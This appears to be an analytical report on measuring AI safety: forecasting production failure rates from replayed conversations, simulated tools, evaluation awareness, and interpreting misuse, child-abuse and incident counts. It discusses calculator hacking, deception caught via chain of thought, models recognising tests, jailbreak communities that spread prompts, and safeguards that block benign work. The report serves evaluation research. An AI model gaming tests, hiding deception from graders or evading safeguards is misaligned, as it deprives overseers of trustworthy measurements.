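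The Challenging Prompts can also be used to forecast the rate itself. For each category, Williams and colleagues fitted a line relating the three earlier models' scores to their real rates, then used it to predict the rate for GPT-5.4. The simulation came closer to the real rate than the line did in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). They don't treat this result as confirmed, because they corrected an error in the fitted lines after seeing the outcomes. The lines are also a weak baseline, because each was fitted to only three points.

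The audit in step 3 has been tested on only one new behaviour, calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1. When Williams and colleagues ran the audit on a simulation of that release, it found the behaviour. The audit was automatic, but they already knew the behaviour existed. GPT-5.4 didn't provide a second test, because they found no new kind of misalignment in production. In 700,000 conversations, a behaviour that occurs about 2.9 times per 100,000 turns should appear around 20 times, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. They can therefore rule out new behaviours more common than that, provided the audit always detects a behaviour that occurs at least ten times. Finding calculator hacking modestly supports that assumption.

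### Separating a change in users from a change in environment

A forecast can fail because users bring different conversations to the new model, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions in which the model really works. To find out which was responsible, Williams and colleagues compared three rates for GPT-5.4:

- its rate when it replied to openings from GPT-5.2's period, which was the forecast;
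- its rate when it replied to openings from its own period;
- its real rate in production.

Apart from chance, the first two differ only because of the conversations, and the last two only because of the environment.

Suppose the three rates are 10, 20 and 30 per 100,000. The change in conversations doubled the rate, the environment raised it by another 50%, and the forecast was too low by a factor of three. If the real rate had been 12 instead of 30, the two errors would have partly cancelled, and the forecast would have been too low by a factor of only 1.2. An accurate forecast therefore doesn't prove that the simulation is realistic.

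The environment caused most of the largest errors. If the simulation had reproduced the environment perfectly, the largest error would have been about 2.5 times instead of 21, due to the change in conversations. Williams and colleagues suspect the main problem was that they generated the replies with different software from what serves real users, and they have since fixed this.

The 2.5 figure is also one of the few direct measurements of how much a change in users can move a safety score. With the model held fixed, the change in conversations between winter and March 2026 altered no tracked failure rate by more than a factor of about 2.5. That is still larger than many of the improvements companies announce. The figure isn't purely a measure of users, because an opening from GPT-5.2's period also contains GPT-5.2's earlier replies, which may lead the conversation somewhere that GPT-5.4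 wouldn't have. The product also didn't change drastically in those months, and Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the method would work as well for a release that gave the model major new abilities.

OpenAI now has a simpler defence against errors in the environment. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it simulated the new model and GPT-5.5 on the same openings and reported the ratio of their failure rates. If the simulation halves every real rate, the ratio stays correct. In older data, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 had simulated harassment rates of 37.6 and 36.5, but GPT-5.2's real rate was 56.0. Multiplying that real rate by the simulated ratio gives a forecast of about 54 for GPT-5.4, much closer than 36.5 to its real rate of 63.4. Over all nine kinds of content in the Challenging Prompts, however, the same correction improves four forecasts, worsens four and leaves one unchanged, evidently because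 the simulation's bias differs from one model to the next.

The environment has become more realistic since then. When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 on its own conversations, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. But OpenAI had changed the simulation so much that it could no longer fairly check the forecasts it had published for GPT-5.5 in April. It has promised to make such checks possible for future releases.

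### Simulating the tools

The environment is hardest to reproduce when the model acts as an agent. A coding agent may run hundreds of commands that read and change files, and each result affects what it does next. OpenAI can't let an unreleased model repeat those commands on live systems because it might delete data or leak secrets, the kind of failures the simulation is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore used a second model to simulate the tools, and tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. The second model could read the original session, run commands in a copy of the code as it was at the time, look up how tools had responded to similar commands, and read from network services without changing anything. To measure realism, they gave GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and asked which was real. GPT-5.4 chose the simulated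 one as real 11.6% of the time when the second model had none of these resources and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

The team had tuned the simulator against this judge over eight rounds, while also improving the judge. In the GPT-5.6 document, the judge is GPT-5.6 Sol, and it chose the simulated session 42% of the time, so a more capable model can still find some differences. The original session is also less useful when the new model takes a very different route from the old one, as a much more capable agent probably would.

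### Ordinary variation within one release

Failure rates also change while the model stays the same. Williams and colleagues compared each rate's week-to-week variation within a release with its change from one release to the next. The median variation within a release was larger than the median change between releases. For the behaviours that moved most, above the 75th percentile, the change between releases was larger.

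This undermines the simplest before-and-after comparisons. If a company compares the last week of an old model with the first week of a new one and finds that harassment fell by a quarter, the drop might have happened without the new model. A large change is better evidence, because the largest differences between releases are bigger than the largest differences between weeks.

Some of the weekly variation is chance. The GPT-5.1 sample has about 200,000 conversations over four weeks. If each contributes one turn, a failure that occurs in 5 of every 100,000 turns would appear two or three times a week on average, and a week with none or with five would not be unusual. OpenAI also adjusted the models' standing instructions during some releases, so changes in users don't explain all of the remaining variation. Whatever the cause, a safety claim that compares failure rates needs several weeks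 of data on each side and some indication of how much the rate normally varies.

It is better to compare the old and new models on conversations from the same period, so that changes in users over time don't distort the result. Before release, a company can simulate conversations with both models from the same openings. After release, it can run an A/B test, which gives some users the old model and others the new one during the same weeks. OpenAI did this for GPT-5 to measure sycophancy, the habit of flattering users or agreeing with them too readily. Sycophancy had forced OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o in spring 2025.

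The sycophancy score fell 64%, from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's standard version, on a fixed set of messages likely to provoke the behaviour. In early A/B tests, the prevalence of sycophancy fell 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. The offline test thus predicted both the direction and the rough size of the real improvement.

This result is encouraging for offline tests, but it covers one behaviour in one release, and OpenAI calls the live figures preliminary. The offline figure is an average score and the live figure is a prevalence, so the close match in percentages may be partly luck. OpenAI had also trained GPT-5 with sycophancy scores as a reward. If a similar grader produced the results, both tests could overstate the improvement in the same way. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 suggest that offline results may match live traffic less closely for other behaviours.

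### 17.8% and 0.056%

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 contains two failure rates for harassment. On the Challenging Prompts, which come from conversations that earlier models handled badly, GPT-5.5 failed 17.8% of the time. When OpenAI replayed representative GPT-5.4 conversations with GPT-5.5, the grader flagged about 0.056% of turns.

The 17.8% failure rate on the Challenging Prompts is more than 300 times the overall rate of 0.056%, but the two figures don't conflict. If requests as hard as the Challenging Prompts made up about 0.3% of traffic and the model never failed on anything else, the overall rate would be close to 0.056%. A developer who wants to know whether a new training method helps with difficult requests should use the first figure, while someone who wants to know how often users encounter harassment should use the second. It would be badly misleading to quote 17.8% as the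 rate for real users, or 0.056% as the chance that a determined user gets abusive text out of the model.

Both figures are for the model without OpenAI's other safeguards, which can block a reply, so OpenAI expects the real rate of harassment to be lower than 0.056%. OpenAI used the same reasoning in the document for GPT-5.4, where it estimated that 99.9534% of outputs would comply with its harassment policy, or about 47 failures per 100,000. Williams and colleagues later measured 63.4 per 100,000 in production. OpenAI describes the estimates in the GPT-5.5 card as experimental and sometimes significantly biased.

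The figures from different system cards can't form a time series either. In July, OpenAI forecast a harassment rate of 8.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 85% lower than April's figure of 56 for GPT-5.5. But when OpenAI simulated both models with the same version of its system, it found no significant change in harassment. Nearly all of the difference must come from changes to the simulation and its graders.

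Two changes passed OpenAI's statistical test. Forbidden sexual content rose by about 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of turns, and harmful replies about mental health fell by about 40%, from 0.03% to 0.02%. The test has a 10% risk of a false alarm for each behaviour, with no correction for testing many of them. Testing ten behaviours would produce one false alarm on average if none had changed, so either result might be noise.

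In *GPT-5.6*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the move towards measuring failure rates on real traffic. For hateful text, thezvi cares little whether someone can extract it with a jailbreak, as long as it is rare in practice. This standard is sensible when each failure does limited damage, because the total harm then depends on how many failures there are. But it is inadequate when a single failure could be catastrophic. Even a rate of one in a billion would not be reassuring if that one response gave someone a working recipe for a biological weapon.

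### Models that recognise a test

In its research on models' reasoning about oversight, OpenAI reports that evaluation awareness has already influenced the results of some alignment tests, which check whether a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Real conversations should give a model fewer clues that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues checked this with GPT-5.2 in three ways:

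| Share of transcripts | Real traffic | Simulated release | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another copy of GPT-5.2, when asked, calls the transcript a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.89–100% |
| The model's reasoning mentions a test of its alignment | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–26.8% |
| The model reasons about how people will grade or monitor it | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76.0% |

The first row shows how easy the tests are to recognise. The copy of GPT-5.2 read each finished transcript and judged whether it came from a test or a real user. It recognised at least 98.9% of the transcripts in every group of tests, often from obvious signs such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. It also mistook 5% of real conversations for tests, mostly ones in which users were trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

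Recognising a test when asked, thinking about it unprompted and acting on it are three different things. In the ability tests, such as mathematics and programming, GPT-5.2's reasoning never mentioned an alignment test, although the copy recognised almost all of these ability tests. The highest figure in the second row, 26.8%, is an average over 15 tests for scheming, and nearly all of it comes from one large test about sabotaging safety research. In eight of the 15, the model never mentioned being tested. Because awareness varies so much between tests, evaluators should report it separately for each one.

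Awareness was slightly rarer in simulation than in real traffic. One possible explanation, from a reply in the forum discussion of Williams and colleagues' paper, is that models tend to become suspicious when a tool returns an error or a file changes unexpectedly, and such events were less common in simulations without simulated tools. If so, a simulation with too few of these events could fail to show how a model behaves when things go wrong.

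The close match for GPT-5.2 may not hold for newer models. When OpenAI replayed internal coding tasks in September 2026, it found signs of evaluation awareness in 9.6% of GPT-6 Astra's sessions and 2.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol's, compared with 0.76% of the original sessions. Several models produced the original sessions, so Astra might also be more suspicious in real work. OpenAI found almost the same rate in simulated and real coding traffic on the broader measure in the last row of the table, which supports that explanation. But given the awareness figures, Astra could still have noticed the simulation in some sessions.

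Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that looks for deception and sabotage, ran traditional tests on Astra and found that the model expressed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at its second-highest reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour in these tests were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment.

### What replayed conversations leave out

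The simulation covers one reply at a time. It can't show a user growing more insistent after a refusal, or a model drawing someone into a delusion over many turns, unless an old conversation was already developing in that direction. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in early experiments and found no meaningful improvement in the forecasts. That result is plausible for common failures, but the experiments don't establish what happens in the rare long conversations that go badly wrong.

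The sample also includes only ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excludes Temporary Chats, conversations with attached files, business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise, and developers who connect to the models through their own software. OpenAI's coding product is covered only in the separate study of the company's staff. People who misuse the models may well choose Temporary Chats or refuse to share their data, in which case the measured rates would understate misuse.

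Some failures are too rare to measure in this way. OpenAI puts the limit of its experiments at about one in 200,000 messages. A failure at that rate would still happen 500 times a day on a service that handles 100 million messages daily. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and then correcting for it, as Pinterest does with its posts. Even oversampling can't reveal failures that depend on an ability the old model lacked, because the old conversations contain no requests that would use it. None of the 20 tracked behaviours deals specifically with biological weapons or cyberattacks, where a single failure could matter most.

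Graders rely on the model's chain of thought to detect deception. For example, they can tell that a model invented a fact if it says so in its reasoning. If later models reason less openly, the measured rate of deception will fall even if they deceive users just as often. OpenAI already reports that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than that of earlier models, so evaluators need to check that graders could still detect deception before treating a drop in the measured rate as real.

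### A public substitute for private traffic

Outsiders can't repeat any of this, because only the company has the conversations. The best-known public alternative is WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its creators offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to have their chats published. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested whether WildChat could stand in for OpenAI's data. They had newer models write the last reply in about 100,000 of these conversations and compared the failure rates with those in production.

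WildChat worked better than its age would suggest. Williams and colleagues found that forecasts from WildChat for GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4 were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking on WildChat conversations at roughly the real rate, although no model did so on hand-written conversations. An outsider can therefore use old conversations to find faults specific to a new model.

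Choosing between models is harder. Predictions based on WildChat correctly identified which of two models would have the lower rate of some failure 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some forecasts were also much worse than the average error suggests. In Sheahan and Carroll's larger comparison, which adds GPT-5 and the older o3, 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. That is accurate enough to tell a common failure from a rare one, but not to confirm that a failure's rate has fallen by half.

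Sheahan and Carroll put the errors for six behaviours connected with agents, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished work, at about 37 times those for the other behaviours. WildChat's conversations contain little of the long work with tools that people now give to AI agents. About two-thirds of the sample have two user messages or fewer, and 3% contain only a greeting.

Outsiders usually can't read a model's chain of thought either. In Williams and colleagues' analysis, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1 when the grader couldn't see the chain of thought, though the difference could be due to chance. The error increased most for concealed uncertainty, where Sheahan and Carroll found that it roughly tripled. This makes sense, since a confident answer looks the same whether or not the model had doubts.

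Anyone can give public conversations to models from different companies, which is an advantage over private ones. Sheahan and Carroll collected replies to 10,000 WildChat prompts from 15 models made by four companies, and used GPT-5.4 to check each reply for misalignment. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for automated alignment tests, and the two methods ranked them almost identically (a rank correlation of 0.973). This is surprising because Petri uses invented scenarios designed to provoke serious misbehaviour, whereas the WildChat prompts come from everyday chats. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both methods may largely be measuring general quality, including ordinary faults such as made-up facts. If so, the agreement would be weak evidence that a model is safe in the dangerous situations Petri was built for.

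The judge in this comparison was an OpenAI model, which might favor replies written under OpenAI's policies. Using o3 as the judge barely changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model, so a judge from another company would be a better check.

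## Counting misuse and harm after release

Failure rates on real traffic describe how a model answers. Once a model is in use, companies and authorities also count what people try to do with it and what harm follows. Each of these counts depends on somebody noticing. If $N$ people use a service, each makes $a$ harmful attempts on average, the company detects a share $d$ of them, and there are $F$ false alarms, the published count is

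$$C = N a d + F .$$

A rise in $C$ is a sign of worse behaviour only if $a$ went up, and the other three change all the time.

| Count | What can raise it without more harm |
|---|---|
| Blocked requests | A stricter filter, or people retrying after a block |
| Banned accounts | Wider rules, or banned users opening new accounts |
| User reports | Publicity, or an easier reporting form |
| Reports to authorities | A wider legal duty, more scanning, duplicates |
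| Entries in incident databases | More press coverage |
| Mandatory incident reports | A new law, or companies learning what it covers |

### Ten times as much blocked

When it released GPT-5.6, OpenAI announced that Sol's cyber safeguards block "roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity" than those of previous models. This could mean several things:

- People attempt more, perhaps because a model that is better at hacking attracts more of those who want to hack.
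- The safeguards catch a larger share of the same attempts.
- The safeguards also stop more harmless work, such as an engineer testing their own company's network.
- The unit behaves differently. If a coding agent splits one task into 50 commands and retries the blocked ones, a single attempt can produce dozens of blocks.

The second reading is the most flattering to OpenAI, but better detection alone could produce a tenfold rise only if the earlier safeguards caught at most a tenth of what OpenAI now considers potentially harmful, since even a perfect filter can't catch more than all of it. If they caught more than a tenth, something else explains part of the rise. The third reading very likely contributes, since OpenAI describes its approach as conservative and acknowledges that it causes friction for benign users.

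Suppose there are 1,000 harmful requests, and the old filter blocks 80 of them along with 20 harmless ones. Two possible replacements each block 1,000 requests in total, ten times as many as the old filter. The first blocks 800 harmful and 200 harmless requests, which reduces the number of harmful requests that get through from 920 to 200. The second blocks 100 harmful and 900 harmless requests, so 900 harmful requests still get through and many more legitimate users lose access.

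OpenAI could distinguish between these interpretations by running the old and new safeguards on the same stored requests, so that the users and the unit of counting stay the same. Security experts would then label a random sample of the blocked requests and another of the allowed ones. To find out whether people attempt more misuse, OpenAI would have to count people or tasks instead of blocks, and divide by the number of users.

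A count of misuse would also need to track what happens after a request is blocked. OpenAI lets users retry the same prompt on a less capable model, so some blocks only redirect a request, which is answered a few seconds later. That may be acceptable if the weaker model can't give dangerous help.

### OpenAI's reports of child sexual abuse

American companies that find child sexual abuse material on their services must report it to the CyberTipline, which the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs. OpenAI publishes its totals every six months. The 2025 figures below come from OpenAI's report for that period, and the 2026 figures come from its *Trust & transparency* page. WIRED published the 2024 figures in December 2025. Weekly ChatGPT user numbers come from OpenAI's funding announcements.

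| January–June | Reports | Pieces of content | Weekly users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 947 | 3,252 | – |
| 2025 | 75,027 | 74,559 | 500 million (March) |
| 2026 | 126,597 | 126,226 | over 900 million (February) |

Between 2024 and 2025 the number of reports from OpenAI rose 79-fold, while its number of users grew about fourfold. OpenAI told WIRED that it had added more ways to upload images and, in late 2024, had invested in its capacity to review and act on reports, both of which would raise the count a lot. The way OpenAI files reports probably changed too, because the average report covered more than three pieces of content in 2024 and about one in 2025. The increase is therefore nearly useless as a measure of how much abuse there was.

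The next year is easier to interpret. Reports rose by 69%, but weekly users rose by about 80%, so reports per million weekly users fell from roughly 150 to 140. This rate is crude because it uses the number of users in a single month to represent six months of use, and some reports may come from products other than ChatGPT. But it shows that growth in users alone could explain the whole increase.

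OpenAI reports requests as well as uploads, according to its *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025), so these totals don't measure how many images ChatGPT produced, either. Someone may upload an old photograph and ask for a description, or ask for a new image and be refused. The refused request is still counted, even though the safeguard worked. OpenAI may also report the same user or image more than once, and it files supplementary reports when it has more information about the worst cases.

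The next totals will be harder to compare with these because OpenAI made several changes on 16 November 2026, including introducing a new image classifier, as it announced in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. OpenAI estimates that the classifier would flag 48% fewer images than the existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). If so, the number of flagged images would fall by almost half even if the amount of abuse did not change, while the number of confirmed cases would stay about the same.

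ChatGPT now warns people who look for abusive material and locks them out for 24 hours. After repeated violations, OpenAI may close the account or report the user to the authorities. A year earlier, its stated policy was to report every instance and ban the account immediately. If warnings replace some of those bans, bans and reports will fall even if people look for the material just as often. OpenAI has also started exchanging warning signs with other companies through a programme called Lantern. This should increase detection, and a single half-year total can't separate that effect from the effect of the warnings.

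### When the rules change the count

NCMEC's national totals have the same problems on a much larger scale. In 2024 the United States passed the REPORT Act, which required companies to report child sex trafficking and online enticement as well as abuse images. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) counts 8,480 trafficking reports from online platforms in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025, and attributes the increase to the law.

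The geographic pattern supports this explanation. NCMEC's *2024 CyberTipline data highlights* compares trafficking referrals in the first and second halves of 2024 for the 32 jurisdictions that had enough of them to compare. Referrals rose in 31 jurisdictions and fell only in South Korea. Trafficking itself could hardly have jumped almost everywhere within six months, but a law that binds the American companies whose services people use in all these places would raise referrals across them.

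A count can also fall for reasons that have little to do with harm. NCMEC's CyberTipline received 36.2 million reports in 2023 and 20.5 million in 2024, a drop of 43%. But NCMEC had begun to let companies bundle related incidents into one report. Thorn's *What the 2024 NCMEC CyberTipline report says about child safety* puts the number of separate incidents in 2024 at 29.2 million, which makes the drop 19%. Part of the remaining drop is due to Meta's introduction of end-to-end encryption, which prevents a company from reading its users' messages, so abuse can continue there without being counted.

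Figures for AI need even more care. Reports with some connection to generative AI numbered 4,700 in 2023. In 2025 there were 1.5 million, but NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* explains that 1.1 million of these came from Amazon, which had searched its AI training data for abuse images. Those reports contained nothing that could identify an offender or a victim. The remaining 400,000 or so include:

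| What the report concerned | Number (more than) |
|---|---|
| Users altering abuse files with AI tools, without a text prompt | 145,000 |
| A link to AI that nobody could specify | 133,000 |
| Attempts to generate material from uploaded images and prompts | 30,000 |
| Abuse images in other companies' training data | 12,000 |
| Users who generated or possessed AI-made material | 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as grooming by chat | 3,000 |

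These add up to about 330,000, so even this breakdown leaves tens of thousands of reports unexplained. AI-linked reports rose more than 300-fold in two years, and about 7,000 reports in 2025 involved people who made or held AI-generated abuse material. Most people would take the first claim to mean something closer to the second. EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026) notes that even the smaller total of about 400,000 doesn't count victims or images.

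Repeated material inflates the file counts too. Only 48% of the 29.4 million images that companies submitted in 2025 were unique, as were 28% of the videos. Images of one child have appeared in submissions more than 1.4 million times over 20 years. NCMEC escalated about 53,000 reports, around 0.25% of the total, as urgent or involving a child in imminent danger. A change in the number of escalated reports would matter more than a change of several million in the total, although that number also depends on how much information companies provide.

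*Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (2024) notes that American law requires companies to report the abuse they become aware of, but doesn't require them to look for it. A company that files few reports may therefore have few abusers, or may search for abuse poorly. NCMEC warns that its figures represent "only a level of reporting" and don't measure prevalence.

### Conversations about suicide and psychosis

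For mental health, OpenAI has published estimates of how many users show signs of trouble. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives these shares:

| Possible sign | Users in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

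TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025) multiplied the 0.15% by more than 800 million weekly users. The arithmetic is right, but the result depends heavily on definitions. The user figure for suicide includes only people who gave explicit indicators of planning or intent. The message figure also includes implicit indicators and thoughts of suicide without a plan, so the two columns in that row measure different things. A user figure based on the wider definition would be higher.

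The share of users affected also depends on the period counted. In a stable group of users, OpenAI's weekly figure of 0.15% could mean that anywhere from 0.15% to 7.8% showed these signs over a year. The low end assumes the same people showed them every week, and the high end assumes different people did each week.

Because the signs are so rare, small errors in detection also change the estimates a lot. Suppose that 0.10% of users truly show a sign, and a classifier detects 80% of them but wrongly flags 0.07% of everyone else. It would flag 0.15% of users, and nearly half of those would be false alarms. If the company then cut the false alarm rate to 0.02%, the flagged share would fall to 0.10%. On a service with 800 million users, the classifier would flag 400,000 fewer people, although nobody's condition had changed. OpenAI says it has to accept some false alarms to find enough real cases,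 and expects its estimates to change as its methods and users change.

None of these figures measures harm that ChatGPT caused. Many people have suicidal thoughts without using a chatbot, and a conversation about those thoughts may help. How often the model answers badly is more relevant. OpenAI estimates that an update in October 2025 cut unsatisfactory answers in production traffic by 65% for suicide and self-harm, 65% for psychosis and similar conditions, and about 80% for emotional reliance. It doesn't give the rates before or after, so readers can't work out how many bad answers remain.

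The improvement looked larger on a test. In OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the share of acceptable answers to difficult mental-health conversations rises from 27.3% to 92.6%, a 90% fall in failures. These conversations are part of OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, so the selection effect probably explains some of the gap between 90% and 65%.

### User reports, threat reports and incident databases

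Users can report bad answers, but how many do so depends partly on whether they expect a response. In September 2025, researchers used a 13-year-old's account to report 20 harmful answers about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders to OpenAI. Two weeks later they had heard back about one, according to the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. OpenAI may have acted on some reports without replying, but people who hear nothing are less likely to report again. Fewer reports could therefore mean that users no longer expect a response.

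Even a detailed official count can mislead. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online services to publish how many user notices they receive and how they enforce their rules. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the company sorts notices by the category the user chose, even when its reviewers found a different violation or none. Removing a piece of content and closing the account counts as two actions. The company also records warnings as suspensions, so if it warned more people, it would appear to be suspending more of them.

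Developers' threat reports describe the most serious misuse in more detail. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that it had disrupted more than 40 networks of abusive accounts since February 2024. That total depends on how many investigators OpenAI has, what they look for and which cases it chooses to publish. The individual cases are more useful than the total. In August 2025, Anthropic described a criminal who had used Claude's coding tool to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. In a count of banned users, this criminal would count the same as someone banned for sending a few abusive prompts.

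Independent databases get most of their information from journalists instead of the developer. The AI Incident Database collects incidents that people submit, usually with links to news stories. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 233 incidents for 2024, 56.4% more than the year before. More people used AI that year and newspapers wrote more about it, so the increase doesn't show that risk per use rose. The database also misses private harms that nobody reports. Researchers can use it to identify kinds of harm, but it gives poor estimates of how often they occur.

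### How people respond to safeguards

People who encounter a safeguard may rephrase the request, share a workaround, move to another model or give up. OpenAI has seen users present sexual requests about children as fiction or role play. It has also seen banned users return with new accounts. Each new account can lead to another ban, so a count of bans can include the same determined person many times.

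Xinyue Shen and colleagues studied how workarounds spread in *Do Anything Now* (2024). They collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts posted online between December 2022 and December 2023 and grouped them into 131 communities of similar prompts. Twenty-eight accounts had kept improving their prompts for more than 100 days. Five of the prompts succeeded 95% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of these had been online for over 240 days. Those models and most of the prompts are now obsolete, but the study still shows that jailbreak attempts aren't independent, because one patient person can supply prompts to thousands of others. The study could not include workarounds that people kept to themselves, or people who stopped after a refusal.

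Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) gave this kind of feedback a general theory in *Performative Prediction*. Machine learning normally assumes that a model's data come from a fixed source. In their theory, releasing a model with settings $\theta$ changes the data it will meet, so the data come from a distribution $D(\theta)$. The model's expected loss after release is its performative risk,

$$\text{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta)}\left[\ell(z;\theta)\right],$$

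where $\ell(z;\theta)$ is the loss on a data point $z$. A developer who tests a new filter on last month's abusive messages measures its loss on $D(\theta_{\text{old}})$. The public will experience the loss on $D(\theta_{\text{new}})$.

When people change their behavior in response to a model, developers usually retrain it repeatedly. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges if people react weakly enough. Their condition is $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$, where $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data move when the model changes, $\beta$ limits how sharply the loss's slope can change, and $\gamma$ is the minimum curvature of the loss.

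Suppose a filter can detect messages disguised up to level $s$, and abusive users disguise theirs to level $10 + \varepsilon s$. Each month the company retrains the filter to detect the previous month's level of disguise. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the level goes from 10 to 15 to 17.5 and approaches 20. With $\varepsilon = 1.2$, it goes from 10 to 22 to 36.4 and rises without limit.

At level 20, the filter is what Perdomo and colleagues call performatively stable, meaning it is the best filter for the data its own use produces. A company that anticipated how users would react might still choose a different filter and end up with less misuse. The theorem doesn't carry over directly to chatbots, because it requires a smooth, bowl-shaped loss and assumes that the data depend only on the current model, whereas real attackers remember what worked on the previous one.

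### What a fall in detected misuse means

Suppose a company detects 500 of 1,000 harmful attempts in one month. It then introduces a new safeguard, and the next month it detects 250. The invented figures below show three ways this drop could happen.

| | Attempts on this service | Share detected | Detected | Missed | Attempts elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1,000 | 50% | 500 | 500 | 0 |
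| Deterrence | 500 | 50% | 250 | 250 | 0 |
| Evasion | 1,000 | 25% | 250 | 750 | 0 |
| Displacement | 500 | 50% | 250 | 250 | 500 |

The company would see the same 250 detections under deterrence, evasion, or displacement. With deterrence, half the attempts stop. With evasion, people learn to avoid detection, so the company misses more misuse than before even though its published count looks better. With displacement, half the attempts move to another service, perhaps an open-weight model that nobody monitors.

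A random audit of unflagged conversations can identify evasion, because it would find three times as many missed attempts as in the other two cases. It can't distinguish deterrence from displacement, because in both cases the company sees only that the users have left. Telling those two apart requires evidence from outside the company, such as forum discussions, abusive material that police recover, or signals from other companies. Lantern could help, but only with services that take part.

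For less serious violations, a company could also run an A/B test of whether a warning stops people from breaking a rule again. But people who open a new account or switch to another model would still look as if they had stopped.

### Duties to report incidents

Two laws now require developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents. In the EU, the AI Act has since August 2025 required developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. Serious incidents include deaths, serious damage to health and major disruption of critical infrastructure. A voluntary code that accompanies the Act sets deadlines for a first report, including two days for infrastructure disruption, ten for a death and 15 for other serious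 harm to health. The Act also has a separate reporting duty for high-risk systems, such as those that select job applicants, but the Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone most of the rules for these systems.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must report it to an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over a billion dollars in damage. It also covers injuries or deaths that result from stolen model weights or loss of control over a model, and some cases in which a model deceives its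 developer to escape control.

The two laws will therefore produce different counts of the same events. One person's death after a chatbot gave dangerous advice could be a serious incident in the EU, but would normally fall outside California's definition. Both counts also start near zero. The trafficking reports after the REPORT Act suggest that increases in the first few years will mostly come from companies learning to comply. California is due to publish anonymised annual summaries from January 2027.

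Another Californian law covers companion chatbots, which people use for company or emotional support. From July 2027, their operators must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. That number will rise if more users are in crisis, but also if chatbots get better at recognising a crisis and offering help, which the law is meant to encourage.

### A minimum monitoring record

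A count of misuse or harm after release needs four other pieces of information alongside it. Much of this is usually missing. For example, OpenAI's published summary for January–June 2026 gives only two totals.

| Entry | What to record | In OpenAI's child-safety summary |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Users, messages and image uploads in the same period | No |
| Detection | The share of real cases found and the share of flags that are correct | No |
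| Severity | Separate counts for refused requests, old material, new material from the model, and children in danger | No |
| Rule changes | The date of every change in policy, law, classifier or penalty | No |

Detection is the hardest entry to fill in. Suppose a filter correctly flags 800 cases in ten million conversations. Reviewers then check 100,000 random conversations that the filter passed and find four missed cases. That suggests the filter missed about 400 cases in total, so it detects about 67% of all cases. Because the reviewers found only four, the 95% interval runs from 44% to 88%. The company would have to audit many more conversations, or oversample risky ones, to notice a fall in detection from 67% to 50%.

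Companies can often check a filter more easily by planting test cases and counting how many it catches. OpenAI points out that doing this with child sexual abuse material is illegal in the United States, even if the material is simulated. Companies therefore have to audit real traffic to measure the detection rate for one of the most serious kinds of misuse, unless the law changes to let approved testers plant cases.

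## Reaching a verdict when the measures disagree

A company that keeps all these records will often find that one measure improves while another gets worse. Averaging them into a single safety score would hide the disagreement, which usually has a cause that evaluators can look for. These are common patterns:

| What the measures show | Likely readings | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Better benchmark score, unchanged prevalence | The developer trained on the test, the test covers requests that are rare in real use, or users now bring harder requests | Give both models newly written items, then replay the same recent conversations with both |
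| Worse benchmark score, lower prevalence | Harder items or a stricter grader | Run the old model on the new test with the new grader |
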